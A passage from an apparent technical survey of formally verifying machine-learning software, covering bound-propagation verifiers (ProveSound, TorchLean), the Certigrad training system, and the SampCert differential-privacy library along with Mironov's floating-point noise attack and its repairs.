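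The benchmark is also easy because its queries cover few inputs. In 600 of the 960 queries, at most two pixels may change, so each has only 5,051 possible inputs. The largest queries have about 75 million. A program could get an exact count by running such small networks on every permitted input. The solver and the counter are more valuable for regions too large to enumerate. Baluta and colleagues also counted inputs for questions about fairness and hidden triggers, with up to 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, but Yang and colleagues did not test on these.

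### What users still have to trust

As with Marabou, both theorems start from a formula that is generated from the trained network and the property by a program that has not been proved correct. Keeping each neuron as one constraint makes mistakes in the formula easier to spot, because a person can compare a line with the neuron it describes. It also avoids a translation into clauses, which could introduce more errors.

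The formula also leaves out the steps that prepare the image. A certificate that flipping any two pixels cannot change the prediction applies to the black-and-white image. Slightly brightening the original photograph could push many pixels past the cut-off at once, and the certificate does not cover that.

For counts, the trusted base also includes both proof assistants, the Standard ML compiler, the hand-written code and the source of random bits.

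### What binarization gives up

Developers cannot apply these tools to an ordinary network they already have. They have to train a binarized one, which is often less accurate. Jia and Rinard compared binarized networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, all trained to be robust:

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Accuracy, binarized | Accuracy, ordinary | Verified robust accuracy, binarized | Verified robust accuracy, ordinary |
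|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 98.95% | 91.68% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.54% | 77.59% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 61.41% | 30.49% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 42.81% | 22.55% | 19.8% |

The binarized networks lost little accuracy on MNIST but 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the smaller bound. At the larger bound, they had higher verified robust accuracy than the ordinary networks on both datasets, but this may be because the verifier for the ordinary networks timed out on 24.1% of the MNIST images and 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. Across all the networks compared, the binarized ones were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify. These figures date from 2020, and training methods for binarized networks may have improved since.

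The networks in the certified tests are even simpler, with at most 51,410 parameters. Before any training for robustness, they classify only 76% to 88% of the test digits correctly, partly because the images are so coarse. Yang and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large binarized vision and language models and to *quantized* networks, which store each number in a few bits instead of one, but they have not yet tested it on either.

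## Proving bound-propagation methods: ProveSound and TorchLean

Most networks in use are not binarized, and many are too large for a search through every combination of ReLU phases. Verifiers commonly analyse them by *bound propagation*, which computes limits on each neuron's value, working from the input to the output. The programs that do this are large, but the mathematics is one short rule per operation, such as ReLU or a weighted sum. The ProveSound procedure proves these rules sound but does not verify the programs. The TorchLean framework instead rebuilds the network, the rules and much of the surrounding software inside the proof assistant Lean.

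### Intervals and linear bounds

The simplest kind of bound propagation gives each neuron an interval. Take a network with two inputs, x between 1 and 4 and y between 1 and 2, and two neurons

a = x + y, b = x − y.

The score of class 1 is R(a) and the score of class 2 is R(b), where R is ReLU. The network predicts class 1 whenever the margin z = R(a) − R(b) is positive.

The smallest possible a is 1 + 1 = 2 and the largest is 4 + 2 = 6. For b, the limits are 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and changes the second to [0, 3]. The margin therefore lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 6 − 0 = 6. Since this interval contains negative numbers, the verifier cannot prove that class 1 always wins.

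In fact it always wins, because z never falls below 2. The interval is too wide because its lower end combines a = 2, which requires x = 1, with b = 3, which requires x = 4.

Linear bounds avoid much of this loss by keeping track of how neurons depend on one another. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper limit that are linear expressions in earlier neurons. Here a and b are already linear, so only the ReLU on b needs approximating. The straight line through the ends of its graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3), is never below it, so

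R(b) ≤ 3(b + 1)/4.

Putting this into the margin gives

z ≥ (x + y) − 3(x − y + 1)/4 = 0.25x + 1.75y − 0.75.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1 and y = 1, where it equals 1.25. The margin is therefore always positive, so the verifier can return "holds".

For an upper limit on z, the verifier needs a line that is never above R(b), and any line cb with c between 0 and 1 works. With c = 0 the limit on z is 6, and with c = 1 it is 4, which is exact. The best c depends on the network and the property, so α-CROWN searches for good values by gradient descent.

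In a deeper network, the widely used method DeepPoly repeats the substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. To compute a lower limit, it replaces each neuron with its lower bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with its upper bound if the coefficient is negative. One wrong rule can make the final limit too narrow, and the verifier may then report that a property holds when it does not.

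### Writing a method as a set of rules

Inventors of bound-propagation methods usually prove their rules on paper. Programmers then change the methods to make them faster or more precise, and the original proofs do not cover the changes. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present ProveSound as a way to automate these proofs. They call the methods certifiers, although the methods analyse whole regions of inputs, as verifiers do.

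Developers write the mathematics of a bound-propagation method in a small language called ConstraintFlow. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) report that this takes tens of lines, compared with thousands in existing libraries such as auto_LiRPA, ELINA and ERAN. Singh and colleagues decided against verifying those libraries directly with a tool such as Dafny, because the libraries are extensive and use techniques such as pointer arithmetic, which make proofs difficult.

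A ConstraintFlow program has three parts: what each neuron carries and what must be true of it, one rule per operation, and the order in which to visit the neurons. In DeepPoly, a neuron carries two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions, L and U. Its rule for ReLU looks like this in simplified form:

```
every neuron n carries l, u, L, U
  such that  l ≤ n ≤ u  and  L ≤ n ≤ U

ReLU applied to neuron p gives
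  if p.l ≥ 0:       (p.l, p.u, p, p)
  else if p.u ≤ 0:  (0, 0, 0, 0)
  else:             (0, p.u, 0, p.u × (p − p.l) / (p.u − p.l))
```

The last line generalizes the one in the example, where l was −1 and u was 3. The conditions shown above come from the paper's prose. The paper's listing has > and < in place of ≥ and ≤, so a neuron whose limits are both 0 would reach the last line and cause a division by 0.

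### One proof for many networks

A rule is sound if correct limits on the incoming neurons always lead to correct limits on the new neuron. If every rule is sound and the limits on the input are correct, then by induction the limits are correct throughout the network. The order in which the method visits the neurons doesn't affect this, so ProveSound can examine each rule separately.

The rule is hard to prove because it has to work in every network, whatever its depth, connections and weights. ProveSound replaces all these networks with a *symbolic network*, which contains only the neurons that appear in the rule. Their values, bounds and coefficients are unknowns, and the only assumption about them is that the existing bounds are correct.

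For the last line of the ReLU rule, the symbolic network has one incoming neuron p and one outgoing neuron c. ProveSound gives the solver Z3 the assumptions

l ≤ p ≤ u, l < 0 < u and c = R(p),

and asks whether c can ever exceed u(p − l)/(u − l). It cannot. If p is negative, c is 0 and the expression is at least 0. If p is 0 or more, c equals p, and the expression minus p is l(p − u)/(u − l), which is at least 0 because neither l nor p − u is positive. Since p, l and u could be any numbers, this one query settles the matter for every ReLU in every network.

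Suppose a developer forgot to subtract l and wrote u·p/(u − l). Z3 could then give the developer the counterexample l = −1, u = 3 and p = 3, where the supposed upper limit is 2.25 but the neuron's value is 3.

Some rules also refer to neurons further back. For example, a faster variant of the ReLU rule replaces the upper limit of p with an expression in the neurons that p depends on. ProveSound identifies which extra neurons the rule needs and adds them to the symbolic network.

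DeepPoly's repeated substitution is a loop, so the developer has to supply a loop invariant, as in Dafny. ProveSound uses Z3 to check it. For the lower limit, the invariant is that the current expression is at most the neuron's value. If the invariant is too weak, ProveSound may fail to prove a sound rule.

The proofs have a size limit because a query to Z3 must have a fixed number of unknowns, whereas a weighted sum may have any number of inputs. Singh and colleagues set a maximum number of neurons per layer and a maximum length for the linear expressions. In their main experiments, both maximums are 2,048 for weighted sums and 10 for pooling. A network may have any number of layers, as long as each stays within these limits. A fully connected layer that reads a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and would need a higher limit. The researchers also timed the weighted-sum rules with limits of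 up to 8,192.

### The methods that ProveSound verified

Singh and colleagues wrote several existing methods in ConstraintFlow and proved their rules sound. IBP carries plain intervals. DeepPoly and CROWN, which share one specification, carry linear bounds. DeepZ, RefineZono and Hybrid Zonotope use expressions with extra variables that range from −1 to 1, and Vegas also propagates limits backwards from the output. The table shows how long Z3 took for some of the rules:

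| Rule | IBP | DeepPoly and CROWN | DeepZ | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Weighted sum | 541 s | 890 s | 855 s | 330 s |
| Max pooling | 4 s | 197 s | 365 s | 376 s |

A developer needs to run each proof only once, so even the slowest of these is practical.

They also verified variants of DeepPoly. One stops the substitution two layers back to save time, and another reuses bounds from earlier layers, as an existing implementation does. They wrote new rules for five operations, including HardSwish and the absolute value, and designed two new methods.

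One of the new methods, SymPoly, leaves the slope c of the lower ReLU line unspecified. The proof covers every c between 0 and 1, so a program could choose any slope in that range without producing a false answer. This is useful for methods like α-CROWN, whose optimisation is hard to reason about. If the optimiser makes a mistake but keeps c in the range, the bounds become looser but remain correct.

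To test whether ProveSound detects unsound rules, the researchers used a program to insert random errors into correct rules. ProveSound found the errors in simple operations such as ReLU and multiplication within about 1.4 seconds, but one error in a pooling rule took half an hour. All the errors it caught in the evaluation were inserted this way, and none came from a published method.

That fits with the errors described earlier, since the average-pooling bug behind α,β-CROWN's false answers was in auto_LiRPA's code. ProveSound would probably have missed it because the bug was in how the library handled the pooling window. A rule for averaging ten neurons can be sound even when the program passes it the wrong ten pixels.

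### From the rules to the running tool

ProveSound's proof covers the ConstraintFlow specification. A user of auto_LiRPA or ERAN runs different code, and no proof connects that code to the specification.

Running the specification itself would close this gap, but the specification describes the computation one neuron at a time. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) calls running it that way computationally prohibitive, since a layer can contain thousands of neurons, and instead compiles the specification into operations on whole layers. ProveSound's guarantee carries over to the compiled program only if the compiler preserves the meaning of the rules.

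The queries to Z3 are about real numbers. A program that evaluates a sound rule in floating point can still round a limit the wrong way, and the deployed network does its own rounding, which is how Murray obtained false certificates. The trusted base also includes Z3, the Python code that writes the queries, and the definition of each operation. If somebody defined HardSwish incorrectly, ProveSound would compare the rule with the wrong function.

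ConstraintFlow can express rules for sigmoid and tanh, but Singh and colleagues did not verify them because the resulting questions may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them.

### TorchLean's shared definition of a network

Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to a file format such as ONNX and give the file to a verifier. A mistake in the export can change the network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that lets developers define a network once in Lean and use that definition for both training and verification.

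A developer writes the network with commands modelled on PyTorch's. TorchLean translates it into a *computation graph*, a list of operations in which each operation uses only the results of earlier ones. Every operation has a mathematical definition that works for several kinds of number:

- With real numbers, the graph is the function that theorems are about.
- With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it is a program that computes the network's output.
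- With intervals or linear bounds, it is a bound-propagation method.

Since all three come from the same graph, the verifier cannot be analysing a network with a missing layer or a different padding rule.

In TorchLean, the size of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that adds a vector of 10 numbers to one of 12. PyTorch sometimes automatically expands a smaller array to fit a larger one, which can apply a bias along the wrong axis without an error message. TorchLean requires the developer to write this expansion explicitly.

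George and colleagues proved that the translation into a graph preserves the network's meaning for a simple class of programs that only compute outputs. They leave the proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work. They also proved that the framework computes gradients correctly for any graph if each operation has a correct derivative rule. For ReLU, the theorem applies only to nonzero inputs, because ReLU has no derivative at 0.

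### A model of 32-bit arithmetic

Lean has built-in floating-point numbers, but its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, cannot reason about them. George and colleagues therefore defined 32-bit floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, in a model called IEEE32Exec. It includes rounding, very small numbers, the two signed zeros, infinities and the special value "not a number". Lean can run this model and prove theorems about it.

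A second model is easier to use in proofs. It computes each operation exactly and then rounds the result, so a proof can bound the error of each step and add up the bounds. George and colleagues proved that the core arithmetic of IEEE32Exec agrees with this model as long as no result overflows or becomes "not a number". They also built interval arithmetic on IEEE32Exec and proved that its intervals always contain the exact result.

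With a model like this, developers can state and detect errors that do not exist in real arithmetic. For example, one way to turn scores into probabilities is to start by computing eˢ for each score s. For a score of 100, this is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the result becomes infinity. Subtracting the largest score from every score first gives the same probabilities without the overflow.

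The model is very slow. In one experiment, a program searched for states in which a neural controller violates a stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, about 80,000 times as long. Of 10 candidates, 9 counted as violations in PyTorch and 7 in TorchLean.

### Checking interval and linear bounds

TorchLean has its own bound propagation, with soundness proofs for selected operations. It can also check bounds from external programs. George and colleagues defined a certificate format for α,β-CROWN. Each certificate contains an interval and linear bounds for each neuron, along with the slopes chosen for the lower ReLU lines. If the search split into cases, the certificate also contains the phase of each ReLU involved. A Lean program recomputes each step and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree.

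Finding good slopes may take many rounds of optimisation, but checking them takes a single pass. In the two-neuron example, the certificate would give the interval −1 to 3 for b and perhaps the slope c = 1. The checker would recompute the interval and the lines without needing any record of how the slope was found.

George and colleagues compared the options on 30 robustness problems for fully connected MNIST networks, in the style of the verification competition:

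| Program | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| TorchLean | linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| TorchLean | linear bounds with adjustable slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External, on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External, on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Interval bounds proved none of the properties, which shows how quickly they widen in a real network. The external program proved more than twice as many properties as TorchLean's own methods. George and colleagues are still working on moving that program's full optimisation into Lean. They accept the GPU results only after the Lean checker has replayed the exported bounds.

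The paper describes TorchLean's results in this table as verified by Lean, but that description needs two qualifications. The test used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, about which the kernel cannot prove anything, so a rounding error could in principle make a bound too narrow. A Python program also converted the networks and properties from the competition's formats into a form Lean can read. TorchLean is meant to eliminate this kind of export step, and an error in it would produce a result about the wrong network.

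Another experiment used a linear classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker confirmed robustness for 318 of them when each pixel value could change by up to 0.02. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. This is an easy case because a linear classifier has one layer and no ReLUs, so the bounds cannot widen from layer to layer.

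### What TorchLean proves and what it assumes

George and colleagues distinguish between claims that Lean has proved, results that a Lean program has checked and assumptions about outside software:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradients | proved, for operations with a proved derivative rule |
| Translation of a network into a graph | proved for simple programs, open for the rest |
| Interval and linear bounds | proved for a selected set of operations |
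| 32-bit model | proved to match the rounding model for finite results |
| Bounds from external programs | checked separately for each certificate |
| GPU kernels, including Nvidia's libraries | tested or assumed |
| Agreement between real hardware and the 32-bit model | assumed |
| The search inside α,β-CROWN | not covered, since Lean checks only its output |

For speed, TorchLean calls *GPU kernels*, which are programs that run on a graphics processor and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. It checks properties such as the size and type of the data before each call, but Lean cannot inspect the programs themselves. The theorems therefore apply to a GPU run only if the GPU's results match the definitions closely enough, and George and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test.

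Such proofs are easy to overestimate, as the treatment of FlashAttention shows. FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention, the central operation of language models, by processing the data in blocks. George and colleagues proved that their formal FlashAttention operator equals ordinary attention. However, they deliberately defined the operator to ignore block sizes, so the theorem does not cover the step in which a GPU programmer is most likely to make a mistake. They state that the proof does not verify any particular GPU implementation.

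The checked results also depend on the software that runs the Lean checkers, because the checkers are ordinary programs, not proofs that the kernel has examined.

### Proving a property of one network

A developer can also prove a theorem about the network itself, without using a verifier. Brucker and Stell (2023) took this approach in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*. George and colleagues describe their work as tools for importing models into Isabelle and proving safety or correctness properties of them.

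For the two-neuron network above, the theorem would be that z is at least 2 for all permitted x and y. If x is at least y, then R(b) is x − y and z is 2y, which is at least 2. Otherwise, R(b) is 0 and z is x + y, which is also at least 2. This proof gives the exact lower limit and requires no verification software except the proof assistant.

But the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU. This proof also applies only to this network, and retraining would change the weights and require a new proof. ProveSound's proofs are about the method, so a developer can reuse them for any network within the size limits.

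A theorem in Isabelle is about the network as defined in Isabelle, so here too the result depends on importing the trained network correctly. For the proof assistant Rocq, George and colleagues cite a formally verified converter by Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2025).

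## Proofs about randomized code: Certigrad and SampCert

Apart from the approximate counter for binarized networks, the tools described so far should always give the same answer for the same input. Other machine-learning software depends on random numbers. Training programs use them to estimate gradients, and privacy tools add random noise to hide what any one person contributed to a dataset. A specification for such a program has to describe the probabilities of its outputs. Two projects, Certigrad and SampCert, have proved such specifications in Lean. Certigrad is a training system from 2017, and SampCert is a library of noise generators that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses.

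### Errors that only distort a distribution

One run on a list of negative numbers exposes the faulty maximum routine from the first section, but a randomized program can be wrong without producing an output that looks wrong. For example, a die that lands on six slightly too often still shows only numbers from one to six, so a tester has to roll it many times and compare the frequencies. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* that it may take many runs to detect a statistical irregularity, and that in adversarial or safety-critical settings no amount of testing may be enough.

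Selsam and colleagues give the example of a developer who works out an average by hand to save computing time. In one dimension, x is a normally distributed number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the program needs the average logarithm of the standard normal density at x. The correct formula is

−½(σ² + μ² + log 2π),

but the developer writes −μ² instead of +μ². For μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the result is off by 0.01. A tester who estimates the average from 100 random draws will typically be off by about 0.07, which hides the mistake. It takes about 20,000 draws before the mistake is twice as large as the typical random error. If the tester happens to choose μ = 0, no number of draws will reveal it.

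Even when a bug visibly disrupts training, developers may blame noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. These problems are so common that a coding mistake can go undetected indefinitely. Selsam and colleagues cite a model in Theano, a machine-learning library, whose loss kept diverging midway through training. Theano's developers agreed that a bug was the most likely explanation only after experiments and comparisons with other systems, and they still had not found it when the Certigrad paper appeared.

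### Certigrad's theorem

Certigrad trains models that make random choices. Its user describes a model as a *stochastic computation graph*, in which each node either computes something from earlier nodes or draws a random number. The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is the sum of the graph's final nodes, averaged over all possible random choices. The training program needs the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Computing the gradient exactly would mean averaging over all possible random choices, so the program runs the graph once and estimates the gradient from that run.

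Write θ for a parameter, X for the values at the nodes in one run and E for the average over all runs. The theorem that Selsam and colleagues proved is

E[bprop(θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(X)],

where bprop is Certigrad's gradient routine, cost(X) is the total of the final nodes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. In other words, the sampled gradients average to the true gradient. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*.

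Suppose the loss is the average of (θ + z)², where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is then θ² + 1, and its gradient is 2θ. On each run, a correct program returns 2(θ + z), which averages 2θ. A faulty program that returned 2(θ + z²) would be too high by 2 on average, but the correct program could have produced any one of its outputs.

The theorem does not limit how widely the gradient estimates scatter. A program that added either 1,000 or −1,000 to each gradient, with equal probability, would still satisfy it but would be useless for training. Developers therefore often rewrite a model so that its loss stays the same but its gradient estimates scatter less. Selsam and colleagues proved two such rewrites correct. One replaces a draw from a normal distribution with μ + σz, where z is random noise that does not depend on the parameters. The other replaces the random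 estimate of one term in the loss with an exact formula, which involves the kind of algebra that went wrong in the example above.

### Finding a bug in the softplus derivative

The first section mentioned a program that should compute the derivative of log(1 + eˣ), the *softplus* function, but returns 1/(1 + eˣ). In the demonstration by Selsam and colleagues, the user tries to prove it correct in four steps:

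1. Replace the specification's name with its definition, so that the goal becomes "for every x, the program's output at x equals the derivative of softplus at x".
2. Fix an arbitrary x. A proof that assumes nothing else about x covers every input.
3. Replace the names of the program and of softplus with their formulas.
4. Run a tactic that applies the known rules for derivatives. The derivative of log u is 1/u times the derivative of u, and the derivative of 1 + eˣ is eˣ.

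Lean then displays the remaining goal:

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

A tester who tried only x = 0 would get the correct answer, 0.5, because the two sides are equal there. At x = 2, the program returns 0.12 when it should return 0.88. Lean calculated the right-hand side from the definition of softplus, so the developer can copy it into the program, and the same four steps then complete the proof.

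The developer does not need a first attempt at the program, because the proof produces the formula without one. Selsam and colleagues wrote part of Certigrad this way. They began with a gradient routine that always returned 0 and tried to prove it correct. Whenever the proof required a branch to return a value with a certain average, they worked out the value and added it.

### Bugs and missing conditions in Certigrad

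The routine they obtained this way was simple but slow, because it handled one parameter at a time and repeated calculations. They then wrote a faster version that handles all parameters together and stores intermediate results (*memoizing*), and tried to prove that it always gives the same gradients as the slow one. The added code was short and simple, but the proof attempt exposed two errors in it, one conceptual and one syntactic. In both cases, the place where the proof got stuck also showed how to fix the error.

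The specification was wrong too, because it claimed that the theorem holds for every graph. To complete the proof, Selsam and colleagues had to add several preconditions:

- Every node has its own identifier, and every final node is a single number.
- Certain nodes are differentiable whatever the random choices turn out to be.
- Every average in the theorem exists.
- The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, wherever the proof swaps the two.

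A simple case shows why differentiability matters. Suppose a node outputs 1 if a random number z is below θ and 0 otherwise. Its average output is the probability that z is below θ, which rises with θ. In any one run, however, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the output, so the sampled gradient is 0. A training program that averaged these gradients would get 0, even though θ affects the average output.

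The user has to show that a particular model satisfies the preconditions. No algorithm can decide all of them for every model, but most models satisfy them for simple reasons. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that proves them automatically in such cases, and used it on an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

They then trained this autoencoder on MNIST with two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. The proof adds nothing to the running time because Lean checks it once, during development. Certigrad spends most of its running time multiplying matrices, which it does by calling Eigen, an optimised C++ library.

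### How one false axiom proves everything

Selsam and colleagues assumed much of the mathematics they needed as axioms, including the existence of the real numbers and of integrals with the usual properties. As with the Dafny certifier's axioms, the risk is that one of them is false. For example, the axiom "x/x = 1 for all x" looks harmless, but it leaves out the condition that x is not 0. It therefore gives 0/0 = 1, and with the ordinary rules of arithmetic this leads to

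0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by any number shows that this number equals 0, so all numbers are equal. The unprovable softplus goal would then become provable, and Lean would accept the faulty program as correct.

The axioms in Certigrad's first draft were unsound in a similar way. To simplify the work, Selsam and colleagues deliberately left out the conditions under which integrals exist, and they completed the main proof with these axioms. They argue that a developer who isn't trying to cheat is very unlikely to exploit such a gap by accident. When they later corrected the axioms, the last two preconditions in the list above became necessary, but the program did not change, so working from unsound axioms had already exposed every bug that the sound proof would have. A user who receives a finished proof from a stranger has more reason to worry,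 because the stranger could have exploited a false axiom on purpose.

The theorem also describes a program that computes with real numbers, whereas the running program uses floating point. Selsam and colleagues concede that this "technically invalidates the specification", but they regard rounding errors as a separate and well-understood problem that further proofs could address. The theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's matrix operations match those in the proof, which nobody has proved. A bug in Eigen or in the C++ code that connects it to Lean could produce wrong gradients.

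Certigrad treats the normal distribution as a built-in component with two parts, a density for use in proofs and a procedure that draws random numbers. It also assumes that the two match. If the procedure drew from a slightly different distribution, the sampled gradients could be biased despite the proof.

### Work after Certigrad

Certigrad appears to have remained a research prototype, but others have since worked on the same problems with fewer assumptions. George and colleagues also prove gradients correct in TorchLean, and they added a model of 32-bit arithmetic. In *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, Koonce describes proofs that the gradients of common network layers, including convolution and self-attention, are correct. These proofs rest on three axioms, and a separate program checks that they use no axioms added by the project. That check would catch an assumption like "x/x = 1"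 even if nobody noticed that it was false.

Tristan and colleagues represent randomness in Lean by giving a program all its random numbers in advance, as an input. A Lean function must always return the same output for the same input, so it cannot draw a random number itself. Earlier projects represented a randomized program by the distribution of its outputs. This turns every draw into an integral, which Lean cannot simplify by running it.

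For example, suppose a program draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The translated program takes two numbers between 0 and 1, u₁ and u₂, as inputs. It sets θ to u₁ and returns heads if u₂ < u₁. The probability of heads is the area of the set of inputs in the unit square that return heads, which is one half.

The researchers used this method to check a textbook theorem about how many examples a simple classifier needs to learn from, and found errors and missing details in several published accounts of it. They also had to write about 2,500 lines of basic probability theory, because Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, had none at the time. Two of the researchers, Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Joseph Tassarotti, later worked on SampCert.

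### Differential privacy and Laplace noise

A randomized program is *differentially private* if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of eᵗ, where t is a small number chosen in advance. So someone who sees the output can learn very little about whether a particular person's data were used.

The most common way to achieve this is to add noise to the exact answer. If one person can change the answer by at most 1, as in a count of people, the noise can come from the *Laplace distribution*, whose density at y is

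(1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ), with λ = 1/t.

Shifting this curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), which is eᵗ. A published count of 103.7 is therefore almost as likely when the true count is 100 as when it is 101. A smaller t gives better privacy but needs more noise.

Large noise alone is not enough to hide the true count. If the noise is always even, the published count is odd exactly when the true count is odd, so anyone can tell a true count of 100 from 101, even if the noise runs into the millions. Mironov (2012) found in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* that floating-point noise has a hidden pattern of this kind.

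### An attack on the last digits

The standard method for generating Laplace noise draws U uniformly between 0 and 1, computes λ ln U and picks a random sign. On a computer, U can take only certain values, and the program rounds the logarithm. As a result, the program produces some floating-point numbers several times as often as it should and never produces others. Adding the true answer shifts the missing values, so they differ between two different answers.

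Mironov examined the possible outputs just above 1.5 when λ = 3 and the true answer is either 0 or 1. The output 1.5 + 2 · 2⁻⁵² can occur only if the true answer is 1, and 1.5 + 3 · 2⁻⁵² only if it is 0. Someone who sees either number knows the true answer for certain, although the two numbers differ only in about the sixteenth decimal place.

More noise does not prevent this. With λ = 1,000,000 and true counts of 100 and 101, differential privacy should limit the change in probability to a factor of about 1.000001, but a single output rules out one of the two counts almost 40% of the time.

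Mironov used this to copy an entire database through PINQ, a system that answers only differentially private queries. His program queried the number of records beginning with each possible character. Each answer ruled out about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeating the query soon left only the true ones. The program then extended every prefix with a count above 0 by one character and queried the new counts. It recovered about 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries. By PINQ's own accounting, the total privacy loss was less than 0.000001.

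The other three general-purpose systems available at the time had the same weakness. Their designers had taken care to block other leaks, such as those through running time, but all four systems generated noise with variants of the same textbook formula, which is correct for real numbers. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was likewise a fault shared by separate tools.

### Repairs that fail and repairs that work

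Two obvious repairs do not work. One is to round the noise to multiples of, say, 2⁻³² before adding it. This protects whole-number counts, but if two possible answers differ by 2⁻³³, their outputs never overlap, so a single output reveals which is right. The other is to make sure the noise can take every floating-point value. Floating-point numbers are closer together near 0 than near 1, so if the true answer is 0, an output between 0 and ½ can have finer digits than the program could produce by adding negative noise to 1. Those extra digits reveal that the true answer is 0 rather than 1.

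Mironov's own repair rounds the noisy answer, rather than the noise alone, to the nearest multiple of the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ. For λ = 3, every output is therefore a multiple of 4, whatever the true answer. The repair also cuts off answers beyond a fixed limit. Mironov proved on paper that the result is differentially private, with a privacy loss only slightly above 1/λ. His proof assumes a carefully constructed source of random numbers and a logarithm function that always rounds correctly, so the guarantee doesn't cover code that uses an ordinary logarithm.

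*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. The attack succeeded against several targets, including deep-learning models trained with differential privacy. Fixes have spread slowly. Eleven years after Mironov's paper, slides by Desfontaines (2023) listed SmartNoise Core as vulnerable and abandoned by its developers, and Diffprivlib as vulnerable for every distribution except Laplace, for which it offered Mironov's repair. OpenDP had also been vulnerable, but its developers had fixed it.

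### Noise made of whole numbers

Mironov noted that programs that use only whole numbers are immune to his attack. If both the true count and the noise are whole numbers, every whole number is a possible output for every true count, so there are no gaps to compare. The noise must take the value n with probability proportional to e^(−|n|/λ). These probabilities are hard to get exactly right because e^(−1/λ) is not a fraction, so any floating-point value for it is slightly wrong.

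A program can nevertheless produce an event with probability e^(−x) exactly, for any fraction x between 0 and 1. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability x, then one with probability x/2, then x/3, and so on until a coin lands tails. The event occurs if the total number of flips is odd. The chance that the first k coins all land heads is xᵏ/k!, so the probability of an odd total is

1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … = e^(−x).

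For x = 1/3, the coins have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/9 and so on. The program can flip the second coin by drawing a whole number from 0 to 5 and checking whether it is 0.

The program can generate noise by repeating the event with x = 1/λ until it fails, counting the successes and choosing a sign at random. It can reach 0 as either +0 or −0, so it has to discard −0 and start again, or 0 will come up too often. Without this step, the noise still averages 0 and looks plausible, but an output of 100 is 2eᵗ times as likely when the true count is 100 as when it is 101. For t = 0.1, that is a factor of 2.2, when the permitted factor is 1.1. An attempt to prove that every n has the right probability would fail at n = 0.

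The simple method is also slow. For λ = 1,000,000, it needs about a million successes on average per noise value. A faster method splits n into a multiple of 1,000,000 and a remainder r. It draws r evenly from 0 to 999,999, keeps it with probability e^(−r/λ) and otherwise draws again, which takes about 1.6 attempts on average. It then counts successes that each have probability e⁻¹, and multiplies the count by 1,000,000 to get the multiple. The probabilities multiply to the same e^(−n/λ), and the method needs only a few steps however large λ is. Such shortcuts are easier to get wrong, which makes a proof more valuable.

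### What SampCert proves

*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. It contains a general definition of differential privacy, a framework for constructing and combining private programs, and Laplace and Gaussian samplers with machine-checked proofs. When programs are combined, each answer reveals a little more. If two programs with independent noise have privacy parameters t₁ and t₂, the probability of a pair of answers can change by a factor of up to e^(t₁ + t₂), so the parameters add up.

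The *SampCert* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes the Gaussian sampler as discrete, which means that its noise consists of whole numbers. The library also covers key results about zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition that suits Gaussian noise.

SampCert's proofs rely heavily on mathlib, which had grown a great deal since 2020. For example, they use mathlib's Poisson summation formula, which converts a sum over all whole numbers into a different sum that may be easier to bound. Lean has checked the proof of this formula too, whereas Certigrad's developers would have had to assume such a formula as an axiom.

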